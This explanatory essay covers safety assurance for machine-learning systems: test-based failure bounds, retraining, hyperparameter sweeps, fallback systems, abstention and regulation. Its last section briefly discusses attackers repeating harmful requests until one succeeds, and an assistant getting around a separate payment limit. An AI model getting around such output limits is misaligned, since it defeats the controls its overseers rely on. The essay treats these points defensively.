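A model with the lowest possible loss can be unsafe when one with a higher loss is safe. The loss of the one-weight model y = wx is lowest at w = 1.6, where it predicts 1.6 instead of 2 for the first data pair and 3.2 instead of 3 for the second. If the model is safe only when neither error exceeds 0.35, this global optimum fails because its first error is 0.4. The weight 1.66 has a higher loss but passes, with errors of 0.34 and 0.32.

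### Acceptance criteria

Safety engineers ask whether a model meets an acceptance criterion, not whether it is the best possible model. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) defines this criterion as the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantees, given that it is working under its stated conditions. For a pedestrian detector, the conditions might be daylight and speeds below 50 km/h, and the guarantee might be that it detects anyone within braking distance in at least one of any ten successive images.

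The probability depends on how often each situation occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly. Burton concludes that any measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

It is also hard to say how well the network itself must perform. A target for the whole system can come from a regulator or a comparison with human drivers, but engineers then have to turn it into a threshold for the network. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) write in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that in many cases engineers cannot derive such thresholds analytically.

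For example, suppose the car is allowed to overlook at most one pedestrian in a million, and it overlooks someone only if the detector misses them in ten images in a row. If misses are independent, a detector that misses people in 25% of images meets this limit, because 0.25¹⁰ is just under one in a million. A detector that misses people in only 1% of images, but always the same people, perhaps those in dark coats, overlooks one pedestrian in a hundred. The acceptable miss rate per image therefore depends on how the misses cluster.

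Standard scores don't make this distinction. Willers and colleagues point out that these scores also count a missed pedestrian 500 metres from a car driving at 30 km/h as heavily as one directly in front of it.

### What can testing establish?

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

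A system that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail this test. With a true failure rate of one in a million, its chance of getting through three million trials without a failure is 5%. Developers can allow a few failures if they run more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a bound of one in a million | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
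| 0 | 3.0 million | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 97% |

They have to pick the row before the test, because an unsafe system has more than a 5% chance of passing if they add trials after each failure until the results are good enough.

At 30 images per second, a camera records three million images in 28 hours, but these are far from three million independent trials, because 30 images of the same person taken within one second are nearly the same test case.

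Trials also give weaker evidence about rare dangers. If one trial in 10,000 involves a child running into the road, three million trials contain about 300 such cases. If the system passes them all, this shows only that it fails in at most 1% of such cases. In a town where children run into the road ten times as often, the system could still fail this way once in 100,000 trials, ten times the original limit.

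#### Using evidence from before the trials

Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) recommends conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited claim about the failure rate and assumes the worst about anything the claim does not specify.

Suppose the limit is one in a million, and before any trials the assessors are 90% confident that the true rate is at most one in ten million. In the worst case, the rate is exactly one in ten million with 90% probability and just above one in a million with 10% probability. A million trials without a failure have a probability of 90% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one. Their confidence that the system meets the limit therefore rises to

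0.9 × 0.90/(0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 96%.

If the initial confidence had been 50%, the same million trials would have raised it only to 71%. So the safety argument depends heavily on where the initial confidence comes from.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the safety argument could come from research on finding globally optimal networks. This is a weak basis, because a network with the lowest training loss can still perform poorly on new cases. Zhao and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet worked out how much most development activities lower the failure rate.

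### Why retraining weakens old evidence

The 3/n bound assumes a constant failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment". Retraining with a different learning rate produces different weights, so the earlier trials tested a different network. A similar test score doesn't establish that the earlier results apply to the new network, because even networks that differ only in their random seed can score the same and behave differently in use.

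Some of the old evidence can still be useful, because the new network's failure rate can't exceed the old network's plus the share of cases in which their outputs differ. If the outputs differ in one case in 1,000, a bound of one in a million for the old network becomes about one in 1,000 for the new one. To get a tighter bound, developers have to run both networks on stored inputs and check whether the new outputs are right wherever the two differ.

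Developers can't keep testing a network on the same stored inputs indefinitely. If they adjust the settings until the network handles those inputs correctly, the inputs have become a validation set. Stored inputs are also a poor test for a network that steers a car, because its decisions change what the camera sees next.

### Evidence about the settings

Burton counts the choice of hyperparameters among the design measures that reduce a model's weaknesses, and uses tests to check whether those measures worked. Developers therefore have to show that the resulting system meets the criterion, not that the learning rate was ideal. It also helps to show that the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of hyperparameters.

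A **sweep** repeats training or testing with settings slightly above and below the chosen ones. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.38 works and 0.42 diverges, so a sweep around 0.38 would show that it is close to a rate that fails. Sweeping a decision threshold or a braking delay takes much less computation because it needs no retraining. A sweep shows whether a small mistake in a setting would matter, but not whether a distant setting would be better.

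Training with several seeds tests the training procedure. If five networks with different seeds all pass, up to 45% of seeds could still produce a network that fails, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes with no failures. If a network will not be retrained, trials of that network are more direct evidence.

Stress tests target situations where failures are most likely. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) reports that choosing high-risk test scenes, such as those with partly hidden pedestrians or crowds, raised the discovery of critical failures from 34.0% to 98.5%. Because these scenes are deliberately unrepresentative, developers need a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate on the road.

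**Recording and freezing the configuration** links the evidence to the system in use. The record has to include the software and numerical precision as well as the weights. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that small differences in arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18% of one network's decisions. That is far below the network's error rate, but 1,800 times a limit of one in a million.

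A **safety margin** allows for errors in measurement. Suppose the failure rate must stay below 1% and a test has 1,000 cases. Seven failures give a measured rate of 0.7%, but the 95% upper bound is 1.3%. The upper bound is below 1% only if there are four failures or fewer. A margin can also come from outside the model. Burton gives the example of driving more slowly in certain weather. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter.

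#### Independent fallback systems

A second system can catch the first one's mistakes. If a camera system and a radar system each overlook one person in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both overlook the same person once in a million. Testing each system to a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes only a few thousand trials.

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose that both fail only in heavy rain, which affects 1% of cases, and that each then fails 10% of the time. Each fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Zhao and colleagues call it an open challenge to work out how reliable each part must be when failures are linked in this way.

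A fallback also has to be safe itself. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained about 500 controllers for simulated factories, using 18 combinations of hyperparameters and 28 seeds. Their method approved each controller, rejected it, or abstained and ran a conventional controller instead. It approved or rejected the controller in 88.6% of cases, and 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe. A conventional controller of the same type as the fallback had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the same comparison, although the version used as the fallback kept further inside its limits.

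When conditions differed by 30% from the agreed ones, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%. These results come only from simulations, one of them proprietary, so they are weak evidence of how often a real factory would have trouble.

### Abstention and the risk–coverage curve

A model can also abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

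For the monitors that Weiss and Tonella tested on distorted digits, risk falls from 26% at full coverage to 4% at 48% coverage.

Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) warns that a more accurate model gets a smaller area even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A safety argument is clearer if it states the risk at the coverage the system will have in use.

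#### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested how well a network's confidence identifies its errors at a new hospital. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at a second American hospital and on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. The study is fairly strong evidence, because it covers 303,768 decisions per network and panels of radiologists labelled the outside images. But the analysis of abstention was exploratory and was added after the researchers had run their planned tests.

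In Hanoi, one network flagged 1,160 findings, and 56.6% of the flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of wrong ones to 42.1%. Across both networks and all sites, the same rule lowered this share by 6 to 14 percentage points.

About 168 of the network's 504 correct flags in Hanoi were in the less confident half. A person would have to look at the images in that half, or the hospital would lose a third of the correct findings. Even in the more confident half, two in five flags were wrong, so confidence was useful but far from sufficient.

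Abstaining on flags also does not reduce missed findings. With thresholds tuned at the first hospital, the same network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there, but only 0.8% (one case in 121) at the second American hospital. It still ranked these images well, so new thresholds would have helped. Chapagai and colleagues recommend retuning thresholds on local cases before use.

Thresholds for abstention have the same problem. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) combined five networks with different seeds and sent images to a radiologist when the networks disagreed or the probability of cancer was intermediate. The system referred 31.1% of images from the original collection and 83.7% from an outside collection, though the figures aren't fully comparable because the disagreement threshold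 was stricter for the outside images. Still, a system that refers five images in six saves little work, even if it is safe.

### What do standards and laws say about settings?

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. According to Burton, ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal. Developers still have to choose and justify the number.

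ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, describes ways to use AI inside safety functions and ways to protect an AI system with conventional safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements, including any to justify a learning rate. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and covers everything from safety requirements and data to monitoring on the road. It sets out a process for building a safety argument but gives no universal failure rate or hyperparameter values.

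Aviation guidance is more specific about training. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to identify the hyperparameters and how they set them, show that training is reproducible, and analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. The paper is not legally binding, and it does not cover reinforcement learning or systems that continue to learn in service.

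The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Under Annex IV, this must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, and the test results. The Act also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand.

The annex doesn't mention hyperparameters by name, although the Act's definition of validation data refers to tuning "non-learnable parameters". The annex also doesn't require sweeps or several seeds, and it lets the provider set the thresholds. The provider must have the system reassessed after any change that affects compliance and that the original assessment didn't foresee. Retraining with new settings could be such a change.

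These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' legislation. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document their training and design choices.

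### Does any of this work for general-purpose models?

All these methods need a stated use, and a chatbot has no fixed one. People ask it for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and next year they will ask for other things. Nobody can draw a random sample of its future cases, so a test with no failures is weak evidence of how the chatbot will handle them. It is also unclear what counts as a failure across so many uses.

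Some users will also try to cause failures. If a harmful request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The relevant failure rate is then the one for the attacker's best requests, which can be far above the average.

Abstention is a weaker safeguard here too. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a method that lets a small language model abstain to keep its error rate below a promised limit. In 27 tests under changed conditions, the error rate exceeded a promised limit of 10% four times, although the model answered only a third of the cases on average. With a promised limit of 5%, the model abstained on every case, so it never exceeded the limit.

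In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) made failure alarms more reliable for robots that follow written instructions by preparing the alarms with cluttered scenes and reworded instructions. On one set of real robot runs, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (here, the share of failed runs that the alarm catches), from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 scored by a rule that always predicts failure. The improved alarm beat that rule on the three other sets.

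One reply to the objection is to argue safety separately for each application. Burton expects many safety arguments to succeed only after developers narrow the model's use. For example, an insurer that uses a language model only to sort letters can define a wrong result, draw a random sample of letters and count the failures. The insurer then has to keep to one version of the model and test again when the provider changes it. Its evidence would not help someone who used the same model for medical advice.

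Safety can also be argued by limiting what the model's outputs can do. Suppose an assistant can propose payments, but a separate program blocks any above €100. No prompt can then make the assistant send €10,000 in one payment, provided that the program works and the assistant can't get around it. This argument doesn't require sampling future prompts or knowing the model's failure rate. Such limits don't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

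Developers can also release a system gradually. Zhao and colleagues describe restricting its use at first, then relaxing the restrictions as failure-free experience accumulates. This suits failures that are frequent enough to observe and mild enough to survive. It is a poor way to learn about rare disasters, and months without an incident are weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who hasn't tried yet.
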